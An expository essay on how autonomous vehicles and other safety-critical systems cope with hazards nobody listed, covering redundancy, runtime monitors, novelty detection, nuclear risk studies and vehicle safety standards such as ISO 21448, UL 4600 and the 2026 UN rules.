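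The calculation depends on friction and working brakes. The Highway Code's *Rule 126* tells drivers to leave a gap up to ten times as long on icy roads. If the braking distance also grows tenfold, a car at 20 mph needs 60 metres to brake, far more than it needs at 40 mph on a dry road. Halving the speed still quarters the braking distance on the same ice, but a company that promised its cars would stop within 12 metres would break its promise. Mass cancels out of the formula, but Brake's *Stopping distances* points out that heavier vehicles take much longer to stop in practice.

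The limit on energy is more robust. Even if the brakes fail completely, a car travelling at 20 mph on a flat road hits the obstacle with a quarter of the energy it would have at 40 mph. But the measure limits only the car's own energy. If a lorry is coming the other way at 60 mph, slowing from 40 to 20 mph reduces the closing speed from 100 to 80 mph, and the energy associated with it by only 36%.

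A slower car also spends longer on the road. If surprises occur at a constant rate per hour, halving the speed doubles the number per trip, so the car's kinetic energy summed over those surprises falls to a half instead of a quarter. The reduction is still worthwhile, and it comes close to the kind of bound defined earlier, which holds whatever the hidden condition is.

### Two votes out of three

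Slowing down limits the harm from a missed obstacle, and engineers can also make the car less likely to miss one. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of BMW's design, in which three channels track objects separately, one using radar, one a camera and one lidar (a laser sensor). The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels detect an obstacle that is too close. The team trains the channels on separate data to make simultaneous mistakes less likely.

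Requiring two votes out of three is a compromise that keeps a single sensor's mistake from either causing hard braking or preventing it. If one vote were enough, a phantom obstacle on any sensor would make the car brake hard, and if all three were needed, one blind sensor could prevent the car from braking.

Suppose each channel misses an object with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. The probability that at least two miss it is

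3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003,

so the vote fails about 30 times less often than a single sensor. Now add a shared cause that occurs for 1 object in 1,000 and blinds at least two channels whenever it does.

| Each channel's own misses | Objects missed per million, no shared cause | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 298 | 1,298 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 3 | 1,003 |

The shared cause accounts for over three quarters of the failures in the first row and nearly all of them in the second. Making every sensor ten times better would reduce the total by less than a quarter.

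A company can easily overlook such a cause. Werling and colleagues give another example, in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. They assume that the sensors fail independently and calculate that the vote fails about once in 90,000 encounters. A company would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data, to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system. But a shared cause that occurs in 1 in 1,000 encounters would make the system fail about 90 times as often as calculated, and it has a 37% chance of never occurring in the 1,000 encounters tested. The company would need about 3,000 encounters without a failed vote to rule out a shared cause this common with 95% confidence, and about 270,000 to rule out every shared cause common enough to double the calculated failure rate.

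Werling and colleagues first assume independence, then model the shared causes they know about, such as stationary objects, which both radar and lidar can have trouble separating from the background. They cannot do this for an unlisted condition. Some of the remaining shared causes are probably unlisted, because engineers choose different types of sensor to eliminate the shared causes they have thought of, and because anything in the surroundings, such as the weather, affects all the sensors at once, whereas a broken chip usually affects one. For example, thick smoke could block both the camera's view and the lidar's laser. The radar would probably still detect the car ahead, but the other two sensors would outvote it.

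Redundancy can handle a condition nobody listed if the condition affects only one sensor. If a strange reflection confuses only the radar, for example, the camera and lidar will outvote it. Gansch and Adee are too pessimistic about such conditions when they say that measures such as redundancy can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty because designers can build only limited knowledge into a system.

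### Several layers of protection

In nuclear power, engineers use *defence in depth*, successive layers of protection, each there in case the one before it fails. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the approach is meant to protect the public and the environment from any hazard of nuclear power generation. Hansson describes the Swedish plan to put nuclear waste in a copper canister, surround the canister with clay and bury both in deep rock. Some of these barriers are unnecessary by the usual calculations, but they are included in case the canister fails for a reason the calculations left out.

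Hansson makes the same argument about a ship that engineers have calculated to be practically unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved, but Hansson would still install them because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose the calculation gives a 1 in 10 million chance of sinking per voyage, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it overlooks something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, and the cost per life saved falls to around $10 million. Nobody can justify the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is in effect the prior of a catch-all hypothesis. But when a calculated probability is this small, even a slight doubt about the calculation matters more than the result. Since one could use the same reasoning to demand almost any precaution, it works best for measures like lifeboats, which are fairly cheap and help in most kinds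 of sinking.

Layers, like sensors, can share a weakness. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded the emergency generators. Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM, notes in *Safety Concept Evaluation with Failure Tolerance Analysis* (2025) that redundancy becomes effective through separation and diversity. Generators on higher ground would have been separated from the water.

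The last layer in a car is passive protection, which includes seat belts, airbags and bodywork that crumples. These let the passenger stop over a longer distance, which reduces the average force. A 75 kg passenger at 20 mph has about 3,000 joules of energy. Stopping over 5 centimetres takes an average force of 60,000 newtons, about 80 times the passenger's weight, while stopping over 50 centimetres takes a tenth of that. Passive protection works whatever caused the crash, but it does not protect pedestrians. It is also not entirely independent of the earlier layers. Werling and colleagues note that a truck's length can make it hard to track, and that passive protection may also work differently in a collision with a truck.

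### Fewer cars at once

A company can limit how many cars are exposed to a problem by releasing new software to a few cars first. Suppose an update contains a fault that causes one dangerous event per 1,000 car-days. The company notices the fault after three events and needs another 14 days to correct it, while the cars keep driving.

| Cars with the update | Time until the third event | Events in the next 14 days | Total |
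|---|---|---|---|
| **3,000** | 1 day | 42 | 45 |
| **30** | 100 days | 0.4 | 3.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the 14 days. If the company could stop all its cars as soon as it noticed the fault, the total would be about three either way. A small release would still help with a condition that affects every car in the same hour, such as a clock change, because at most 30 cars could fail together.

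The trial takes 100 days and does not help against rare faults. If a fault causes one event per million car-days, 30 cars would drive for about 90 years on average before the first event.

### Evidence from unforeseen failures

British Airways flight 38 is a good example. Nobody had foreseen that ice would block its fuel, but everyone survived the crash. The cabin structure, seat belts and evacuation slides worked regardless of why the engines had lost thrust. The passengers were also lucky that the aircraft came down on grass just short of the runway.

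A fire at Browns Ferry damaged all five emergency cooling systems, but operators kept the reactor cool with pumps intended for other purposes. The trained operators deserve more credit for this than the design does.

Sweden has rebuilt many roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic, which has reduced deaths on them by around 80%. The barrier stops a car from crossing into oncoming traffic whether the driver fell asleep or swerved to avoid an elk. The figure covers all accidents on these roads, including those with unforeseen causes, but does not show how many had such causes.

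Nobody seems to have counted how often such measures succeed against unforeseen causes in general. Famous accidents are a poor guide to the success rate, because a measure that stops a problem early may leave nothing for investigators to report.

### The objection that these measures have lists of their own

Measures that do not need a list of causes still depend on designers' judgments about what is dangerous, and designers can overlook something. Those who limit a car's speed have decided that kinetic energy is the main concern. Those who design an airbag have chosen which directions of collision to protect against, and those who make a car stop when in doubt assume that a stationary car is safe. Even inherently safe design depends on knowing the hazards. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers replaced toxic and flammable coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed harmless, and chemists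 discovered only in the 1970s that these could destroy the ozone layer.

The objection is correct, but the list of factors that affect a collision's consequences is much shorter than the list of its possible causes, which has no obvious end. When BMW's engineers first assess a hazard, they consider only what affects the consequences. At this stage they treat needless braking as one behaviour, whether it comes from a flipped bit in the hardware, a programming error or a wrongly classified object. They also leave out rain where it makes a collision more likely without changing how bad it would be. Werling and colleagues say this significantly reduces the number of scenarios and makes the analysis tractable. They list impact speed, the masses of the vehicles and the angle of the collision as typical factors for predicting how badly people will be hurt.

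The shorter list is also more stable. A software update can introduce new driving errors, as one did when it made Waymo's cars mishandle school buses, but it can't add a new form of energy to a collision. Engineers who have tested a crash structure at a given speed and angle don't have to repeat the test when the prediction software changes.

This reply works well for energy and fairly well for the directions of a collision, since a car can be hit from only a limited number of sides. It is weakest for safe states, because whether it is safe to stop depends on where the car is. Werling and colleagues also concede that they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazardous behaviours. These measures replace an open-ended list with shorter ones that are easier to test but still need to be checked.

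### Speed, usefulness and the danger of stopping

This kind of caution restricts BMW's system to slow motorway traffic jams. In Werling and colleagues' worked examples, the engineers also exclude rain and roadworks, and drop automatic lane changes because the planned sensors seem unlikely to make them safe enough. Such restrictions can even make the safety target harder to meet. If the target is to do better than human drivers, it becomes stricter when humans also have fewer accidents under the easier conditions.

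People tend to use up a safety margin once they have it. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have been known to drive faster or brake later. A company that raises its speed limit whenever its sensors improve would similarly lose some of its protection against whatever the sensors still miss.

A car can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight. But stopping is dangerous on a level crossing, in rising water or in the fast lane of a motorway, and the condition that makes a safe stop necessary may also prevent it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that loses control of its steering on a slippery road and tries to brake to a standstill. The slippery surface also makes braking less effective, so the car may still crash.

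Smoke across a motorway poses a similar problem. A car that carries on may hit something it cannot detect, and one that stops in its lane may be hit by the next driver, who cannot see it. Slowing down early and leaving the road before the smoke would be safer, but the car can do that only if it detects in time that something is wrong.

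## Detecting an unlisted condition during operation

Software can monitor a car while it drives and switch it to a fallback, such as slowing down or stopping, when something seems wrong. The monitor can check whether the surroundings fall within the declared ODD, whether the sensor data resemble the training data, or whether different parts of the system agree. These checks differ considerably in how well they would detect an unlisted condition such as smoke.

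| What the monitor checks | Possible sign of smoke | How it could miss the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed attributes** | A listed value changes, such as measured visibility | No listed value changes |
| **Familiarity of the input** | The images look unlike the training images | The smoke looks like ordinary fog |
| **Consistency** | The radar detects a car that the camera and lidar miss | All the sensors miss the same car |

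### Checking the listed attributes

Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, describe a monitor for weather, traffic rules and road damage. In rain, it sets a speed limit in four steps:

1. It calculates the depth of water on the road from the intensity of the rain, and the friction coefficient μ from the depth.
2. It calculates, also from the rain, the greatest distance D at which the lidar can detect an object.
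3. It finds the speed v at which the car needs exactly this distance to stop:

   D = (v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½ρ²a,

   where ρ is the response time and a is the car's greatest acceleration during it.
4. It compares this speed with the speed at which the tyres would lose contact with the road, and passes on the lower of the two.

With μ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2 m/s², a lidar range of 60 metres allows a top speed of about 76 km/h, and a range of 30 metres allows about 50 km/h.

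Smoke would not lower this limit, because the monitor calculates the lidar's range from the rain. On a dry, smoky motorway it would use the full range and permit full speed. If the monitor measured the range directly, for example by checking how far away the lidar still detects the road's edge, it would respond to smoke even without an entry for smoke.

The same team's check for road damage does assess damage by its effect on the car. It fits a flat surface to the lidar's measurements of the road, picks out whatever lies too far above or below that surface, and simulates how hard each bump or hole would shake the car. Engineers therefore don't have to list every kind of bump. But the check would miss a patch of oil, because oil lies flat.

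### Learning which conditions are safe

Engineers can also let an algorithm find the safe conditions. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. They built the monitor as follows:

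1. They simulated 500 runs with different times of day, clouds, rain and starting positions.
2. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft mostly stayed close enough to the centreline shortly afterwards.
3. An algorithm learned a *decision tree*, a series of simple questions that predicts this label from the conditions.
4. When the tree predicted trouble, a safe controller took over from TaxiNet. In the simulation this was a simple imitation of human steering.

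The monitor raised most of its alarms in clear weather between noon and 6 pm, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. The monitor had no attribute for shadows, but time of day and cloud cover predicted them well enough. These predictions might fail on a runway that points in another direction, where the shadow would fall differently.

Even with the monitor, the aircraft strayed in many simulations near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where black skid marks covered the centreline. Time and weather don't predict skid marks, so the team had to notice what these failures had in common and add a variable for them. The new monitor took control from TaxiNet after 10 time steps on skid marks and returned it afterwards. People still had to choose the variables for which the algorithm could determine safe values.

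Those variables must also be observable during operation. Torfah and colleagues advise against basing the monitor on the camera images or the network's output, because these may be unreliable. A real aircraft would therefore need some other way to detect skid marks.

*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates a formal definition of the ODD that Torfah's group developed in 2022. A sequence of observations belongs to the ODD only if every run that could produce it stays safe for the next *d* time steps. If a clear road and a smoky one produce the same observations, and the smoky one could lead to a crash, the definition excludes both. But a monitor learns from simulated runs, and a simulator that doesn't model smoke never produces the run that would exclude them.

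Cluitmans trained decision trees to prevent a simulated car from hitting a parked one. The trees worked well in a simple scenario, with very few collisions and a stable alarm rate, but in more complex scenarios they raised far more alarms than the number of collisions justified.

A monitor can also choose between several AI controllers before it resorts to a fail-safe. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates each controller's probability of breaking a safety rule in the current context, such as rain at night, and selects the controller with the lowest. If none is safe enough, the fail-safe takes over. The method limits how much worse this choice can be than the best available one, provided a simple statistical model describes the probabilities correctly. In two simulated driving scenarios,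 it was safer and performed better than methods that ignored the context. However, an unlisted condition such as smoke can affect the choice only if it changes one of the context variables.

### Assumptions about sensor readings

In introspective environment modelling, the car monitors an assumption about its sensor readings. Seshia derives one by hand for the line of slower cars and also shows how an algorithm can find such assumptions. In the example for the algorithm, car A must keep car B in sight on a road divided into cells, while car C may cut in between them.

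1. The algorithm finds all the ways the other cars can force A to lose sight of B.
2. It draws them as a graph, in which arrows stand for moves and lead from the starting position to failure.
3. It selects a set of arrows whose removal would break every path to failure. Each must lie at least a chosen number of steps before the failure, so that the driver has time to react.
4. The monitor watches for these moves and alerts the driver if one occurs.

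With one step of warning, the algorithm produced three moves to watch for. The method assumes that A can observe the positions of the cars, and it needs a *sensor model*, which describes the readings that the sensors can produce. Seshia calls the example's sensor model highly simplified. Realistic sensor models are hard to build, but Seshia expects them to be easier to build than models of the world, since there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. Seshia and colleagues also want engineers to keep updating their environment models with data from real and simulated driving.

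*Assumption generation* can also protect a system from its own neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe, much as the earlier algorithm did for the motorised gate. A monitor then checks the outputs against this assumption during operation. This avoids modelling everything that could confuse the network, but the guarantee still depends on the model of the rest of the system. If that model is based on a dry runway, for example, the guarantee may not hold on ice.

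### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how familiar each input is and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes a common design that uses an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress its training images and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the input is new. The detector can flag smoke even if nobody listed it, as long as smoke looks different enough from the training images.

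Another approach trains a model to estimate how probable each image is and flags the improbable ones. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses cases where this fails. Models trained on pictures of clothing assign higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on photos of animals and vehicles assign higher probabilities to house numbers than to animals and vehicles. A detector based on such a model performs worse than random guessing on these images.

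They attribute this to errors in the models' estimates. If the new images could never have come from the training distribution, a perfect model would give them a probability of zero and detect them all, so better models could help.

No detector can work against every other distribution, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution. A detector reduces each image to a score, and many different images receive the same score. So a new distribution can contain different images but produce the same mix of scores. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary images, it will also flag exactly 1% of the new ones, which is no better than chance.

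Suppose 40% of training scenes show an open road in good light, and drizzle, dusk and low sun make up 20% each. The detector scores each scene by how common its type was in training. In another region, 40% of scenes show the open road and the other 60% show low sun. In both the training data and the new region, 40% of scenes score 0.4 and 60% score 0.2, so the detector can't tell them apart by their scores. A different score might reveal this change but would miss some other one.

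The theorem doesn't show that detecting smoke is hopeless, because the alternative in this example contains only familiar scenes in a new mixture. The new mixture matters for the failure rate, but people don't usually call that novelty. Developers have to say which kinds of novelty a detector should find, and its test results apply only to those kinds. They can't specify a condition in advance if nobody has thought of it.

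### When a detector can learn

Developers usually train a detector on normal data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when this is enough. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough normal data, performs arbitrarily close to the best available classifier, whichever of the permitted kinds of novel data appears later.

A system cannot learn to detect unlisted conditions if those conditions can be anything. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be either normal or novel. A grey blur in an image might be harmless mist or the edge of a smoke cloud. The best response depends on how often such a blur is smoke, and recordings of normal driving contain no information about that.

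Removing the overlap doesn't always help. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images with a million pixels has more than seven million digits, so learnability in principle is little assurance that a realistic amount of data would be enough.

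Some results are more encouraging. Fang and colleagues say that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones clearly differ from the normal ones in content and style, but they warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by letting the required amount of data depend on the distributions. However, a company that doesn't know what it will encounter still can't tell from this result when it has enough data.

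### Unfamiliar scenes and mistaken systems

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss many errors, because systems also fail in conditions their engineers anticipated. Waymo's engineers had provided for school buses, and the cars still drove past them. The detector could also raise unnecessary alarms. A car covered in artificial flowers may look unlike anything in the training data, but a system that keeps its distance from any solid object will handle it well.

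Rabiee and Biswas add that detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't capture uncertainty from noisy data or a partly hidden view. For example, software may misjudge the distance to an object in shadow even if its training data included many shadows.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 scenes, of which 50 are unfamiliar. The car mishandles 10 of the unfamiliar scenes and 10 of the familiar ones. A detector that flags exactly the 50 unfamiliar scenes scores perfectly at detecting novelty, but it catches only half the errors, and 40 of its 50 alarms are for scenes the car handles correctly. To learn whether a detector makes the car safer, engineers need to measure how many of the car's errors it catches in time.

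### Why most alarms would be false

Rare conditions cause a further problem. Suppose a dangerous unlisted condition appears in 1 scene out of 100,000, each scene lasts 10 seconds, and a detector catches 95% of these dangerous scenes. In 10 million scenes there are 100 dangerous ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags an ordinary scene:

| Ordinary scenes flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Average driving time per false alarm |
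|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | About 100,000 | 0.09% | 17 minutes |
| **1 in 1,000** | About 10,000 | 0.9% | 2.8 hours |
| **1 in 100,000** | About 100 | 49% | 278 hours |

If fewer than one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes will be right in fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but usually makes the detector miss more dangerous scenes.

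If false alarms were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. However, a harmless but odd-looking bridge will probably trigger alarms in several consecutive scenes.

Torfah and colleagues warn that people start to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms. They still consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they trained their decision trees to favour avoiding missed dangers. The resulting monitors raised more false alarms but missed fewer situations in which the aircraft left the runway. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the fallback. Slowing slightly every 17 minutes would be a nuisance, but making an emergency stop on a motorway that often would be dangerous.

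### Disagreeing sensors and failed predictions

In BMW's two-out-of-three voting system, the camera and lidar can outvote a radar that correctly detects a car through smoke. The vote discards this disagreement, but a monitor can use it to detect a problem. If each sensor independently misses 1% of objects, the three disagree about roughly 3% of them, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that something is wrong. But the chance that they disagree about at least five of the next ten objects is about 1 in 200,000, so that many disagreements would be a good reason to slow the car down, even if no engineer had thought of smoke.

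This calculation also assumes that the objects are independent. A row of identical signs that the radar can't detect would produce a false alarm, while smoke that hid a car from all three sensors would produce no disagreement.

Robots can use such disagreements to learn when their perception is unreliable. In Rabiee and Biswas's method, *introspective perception*, a robot compares its estimates with other sensor data and with what it observes at other times, and records where they conflict. It then trains a second model to predict the size of the errors from the raw sensor data, without human labels. Rabiee and Biswas tested the method on judging distance with two cameras and on tracking a robot's position, and it significantly reduced errors in the robot's estimate of its own state.

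Because the robot learns in the environment where it works, it can discover that its distance estimates fail on a polished floor, for example, even if its developers never considered that surface. But it has to encounter the problem first, and it can't learn from errors that never cause a conflict.

A monitor can also compare the car's predictions with what happens. If the car slows less than expected when it brakes, the road is probably slippery, whether from ice, oil or spilled grain. But the monitor can detect this only when the car brakes. On British Airways flight 38, comparing the thrust requested with the thrust delivered would have revealed the problem only when the aircraft was already on its approach.

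### Familiar objects in an unusual arrangement

*Semantic anomaly detection* looks for scenes whose meaning is unusual even if the objects in them are not, such as Koopman's road worker with a stop sign on a loose pole. A detector that compares images with training data may not flag the person, the pole or the sign as unusual.

Engineers could show the scene to a language model that accepts images and ask whether anything in it calls for different driving. The model's training text may mention that road workers carry signs, so nobody has to list them. But in the safety tests described earlier, such models often recognised a relevant detail and still missed the danger of the combination. Those tests didn't involve driving, so they are only a reason for caution. The base-rate problem applies here too, because if a model flags one in every hundred ordinary scenes, nearly all its alarms will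 be false.

### A fallback that works in the same condition

Detecting smoke helps only if the fallback is safe in smoke. Torfah and colleagues use the *Simplex architecture*, in which a monitor switches from a capable but unverified controller to a simpler, verified one. Engineers verify the simpler controller against a model of the environment, and that model may also omit smoke. For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues suggest that the safe controller could stop the aircraft. Stopping may be safe on an empty runway but not when another aircraft is about to land there.

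The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. In Cluitmans' simulations, the fallback is to brake, and the car can still crash after a correct alarm if it has too little time to stop. Cluitmans therefore also counts the runs that end in a collision, which tests the monitor and the fallback together.

A car can respond in stages, slowing down when the evidence of an unlisted condition is weak and leaving the road or stopping when it is strong. This makes false alarms less disruptive. The car can also request help from a remote human, one of the fallbacks in Koopman's essay. A person may recognise smoke at once, but sees only what the car's sensors transmit and takes time to respond, so the car still has to stay safe while it waits.

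## What standards and safety cases accept in place of completeness

A regulator or the manufacturer has to decide whether a car may drive on the road before anyone can monitor it there, and without knowing whether the list of operating conditions is complete. Nuclear regulators have had to make similar decisions since the 1970s.

### Accidents missing from the reactor study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how likely a reactor core was to melt. The study team drew *event trees*, which trace what could follow from an initial problem such as a burst pipe, and used fault trees to calculate how often each safety system would fail. They added up the probabilities of the sequences that ended in a melted core. The total left out any sequence they had not drawn, so the result depended on how many important ones they had missed.

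The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that it is "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They wrote that what matters is reasonable assurance that only small contributions are missing. They counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

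The members disagreed about whether the study met this standard. Since 1975, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the risk, and several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed no warning signs of an unlisted type of major accident, except possibly the Browns Ferry fire. Some members concluded that unlisted sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could analyse so complex a plant well enough to be confident. The lowest rate of core melts that operating experience could rule out was somewhat under a hundred times the calculated rate, so confidence in the calculated rate depended on the trees.

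The whole group agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty. The NRC accepted that the peer review had been inadequate and withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. The electric utilities' research institute, EPRI, was less critical. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study had probably overestimated the risk, and that any underestimate would be by a factor of less than four.

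In March 1979, six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a disturbance in normal operation. Coolant then escaped through a stuck valve, and the operators misread the situation. The 1975 study had already identified such disturbances, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Acting on the existing list would probably have helped more than making it more complete.

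### What nuclear regulators now ask for

The NRC's current guidance is NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, last revised in 2017). It uses the term *completeness uncertainty* for uncertainty about sources of risk that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out, and divides it into two kinds.

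Analysts know about some of the omissions, which may include earthquakes or accidents while the reactor is shut down. The plant's operator can extend the analysis to cover these, or use a *bounding analysis*, which assumes the worst credible outcome and shows that even this would hardly affect the risk. NRC staff check the reasoning and, if it is inadequate, may reject the application.

A bounding analysis cannot deal with an unknown omission, because the analyst has to name something before working out its worst outcome. Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts could believe and has a sound technical basis. The sudden release of ice on British Airways flight 38 might not have met that definition in 2007. For unknown sources of risk, Drouin and colleagues rely on monitoring followed by corrective action, and on other measures such as safety margins.

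The staff also compare the calculated risk with the NRC's guideline, and generally do not audit the PRA if the risk is about a tenth of the guideline or less. Unlisted sources would then have to add about nine times the calculated risk or more to reach the guideline. That is a large margin for omissions, but nobody can calculate whether it is enough.

### Three standards for road vehicles and one for aircraft

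ISO 21448 takes a similar approach to cars. The manufacturer sets an *acceptance criterion*, such as a maximum rate of crashes caused by needless braking, and derives test targets from it. Engineers then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for instance through long road tests or randomised simulation. The manufacturer may release the car if the evidence indicates that the remaining risk, including the risk from unknown scenarios, meets the criterion. The manufacturer must keep watching for new hazards once the car is in use.

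Koopman and Widen object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the standard assumes developers can find enough of the hazards before release, which may be impossible if the risk has a heavy tail.

They think UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, handles this better. (Koopman led its drafting, so he is not a neutral judge.) The developer has to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600 provides long lists of prompts about unusual conditions and strongly recommends adding up the risks instead of judging each hazard separately. It also accepts that considerable uncertainty may remain at release, so developers have to track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that test the safety case's claims during operation.

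Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its car detects at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians from 40 metres away. If the rate in service drops to 990 per 1,000, the claim is false, whether the cause is smoke, a dirty lens or something nobody has identified. To detect that drop, the company needs some way to discover which pedestrians the car missed.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating highly automated vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448, so its approach to unknown scenarios is much the same.

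For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the declared ODD. An applicant can meet this requirement and still miss an attribute that the ODD omits, just as a test team can reach 100% pairwise coverage without testing smoke. The guidance also calls for monitoring inputs during operation and continuing to assess safety in service, which gives engineers another chance to notice the omission.

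### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Because countries belong to different treaties, there are two sets of rules, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The UN Regulation was not yet final in early December. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and then notified governments. The draft counts as adopted unless enough of them object within six months of the notice.

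The technical regulation requires manufacturers to set up a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the January draft required vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

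The rules seem to deal with unlisted conditions mainly through monitoring. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's commentary on the January draft, explains that manufacturers must report certain occurrences to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis. In October the European Commission proposed going further by requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would help if an unlisted condition disabled many cars at once.

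| Document | What it asks for in place of a complete list | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| **NUREG-1855** | Safety margins and monitoring | NRC staff |
| **ISO 21448** | Evidence that the remaining risk meets a criterion fixed in advance | The manufacturer and any assessor it engages |
| **UL 4600** | An argument about total risk, with indicators that test it in service | The developer and an independent assessor |
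| **ISO/TS 5083** | Much the same as ISO 21448 | The manufacturer and any assessor it engages |
| **EASA guidance** | Data that cover the ODD, and monitoring of inputs | EASA, as part of certification |
| **UN Regulation** | A safety case, an audited management system and reports from service | The national authority that grants approval |

Under the UN Regulation, a country that accepts another's approval relies on a safety case that the other country's authority checked. That authority may know little about road conditions in the country accepting the approval.

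### The claim that all hazards have been identified

Safety cases often include the claim that the developer has identified all hazards. The evidence is usually records of a HAZOP or similar study, the participants' qualifications, and a comparison with published hazard lists. This shows that the team searched carefully, but does not show that it found every hazard. A more defensible claim would be that the team searched in specified ways and that the hazards it missed cause less than a stated amount of harm. The team can support the second part with failure counts from testing and service.

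Reviewers can test such claims by looking for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. In 2013, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University based a method called *eliminative argumentation* on this idea. Its users list the doubts about a claim and try to remove each one with evidence or a design change. Confidence grows as they remove more doubts. They record progress as the number of doubts removed out of the total, such as 8 out of 10, which is not a probability.

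*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, faulty evidence and missing requirements. Another category, uncertainty, includes *ontological* defeaters, which are risks that nobody has identified. One of the paper's examples is a small drone meant to identify and avoid obstacles. The doubts below come from the paper, and the answers are illustrative.

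| The drone avoids obstacles, unless… | Type | Possible answer | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad sensor data hide an obstacle** | Epistemic | A second sensor checks the first | Yes |
| **Random turbulence interferes** | Aleatoric | The drone keeps a larger distance | Yes |
| **An unforeseen phenomenon makes it misidentify an obstacle** | Ontological | No specific answer | No |

The team has removed 2 out of 3 doubts. Then a drone in service mistakes a wet glass roof for open sky and hits it. The team adds this as a fourth doubt, which makes the score 2 out of 4, and a repair brings it to 3 out of 4. Anyone who read the scores as fractions would think the drone was safer after the crash and repair than the team originally believed. But the total counts only doubts that somebody has expressed, and the "unforeseen phenomenon" is still there.

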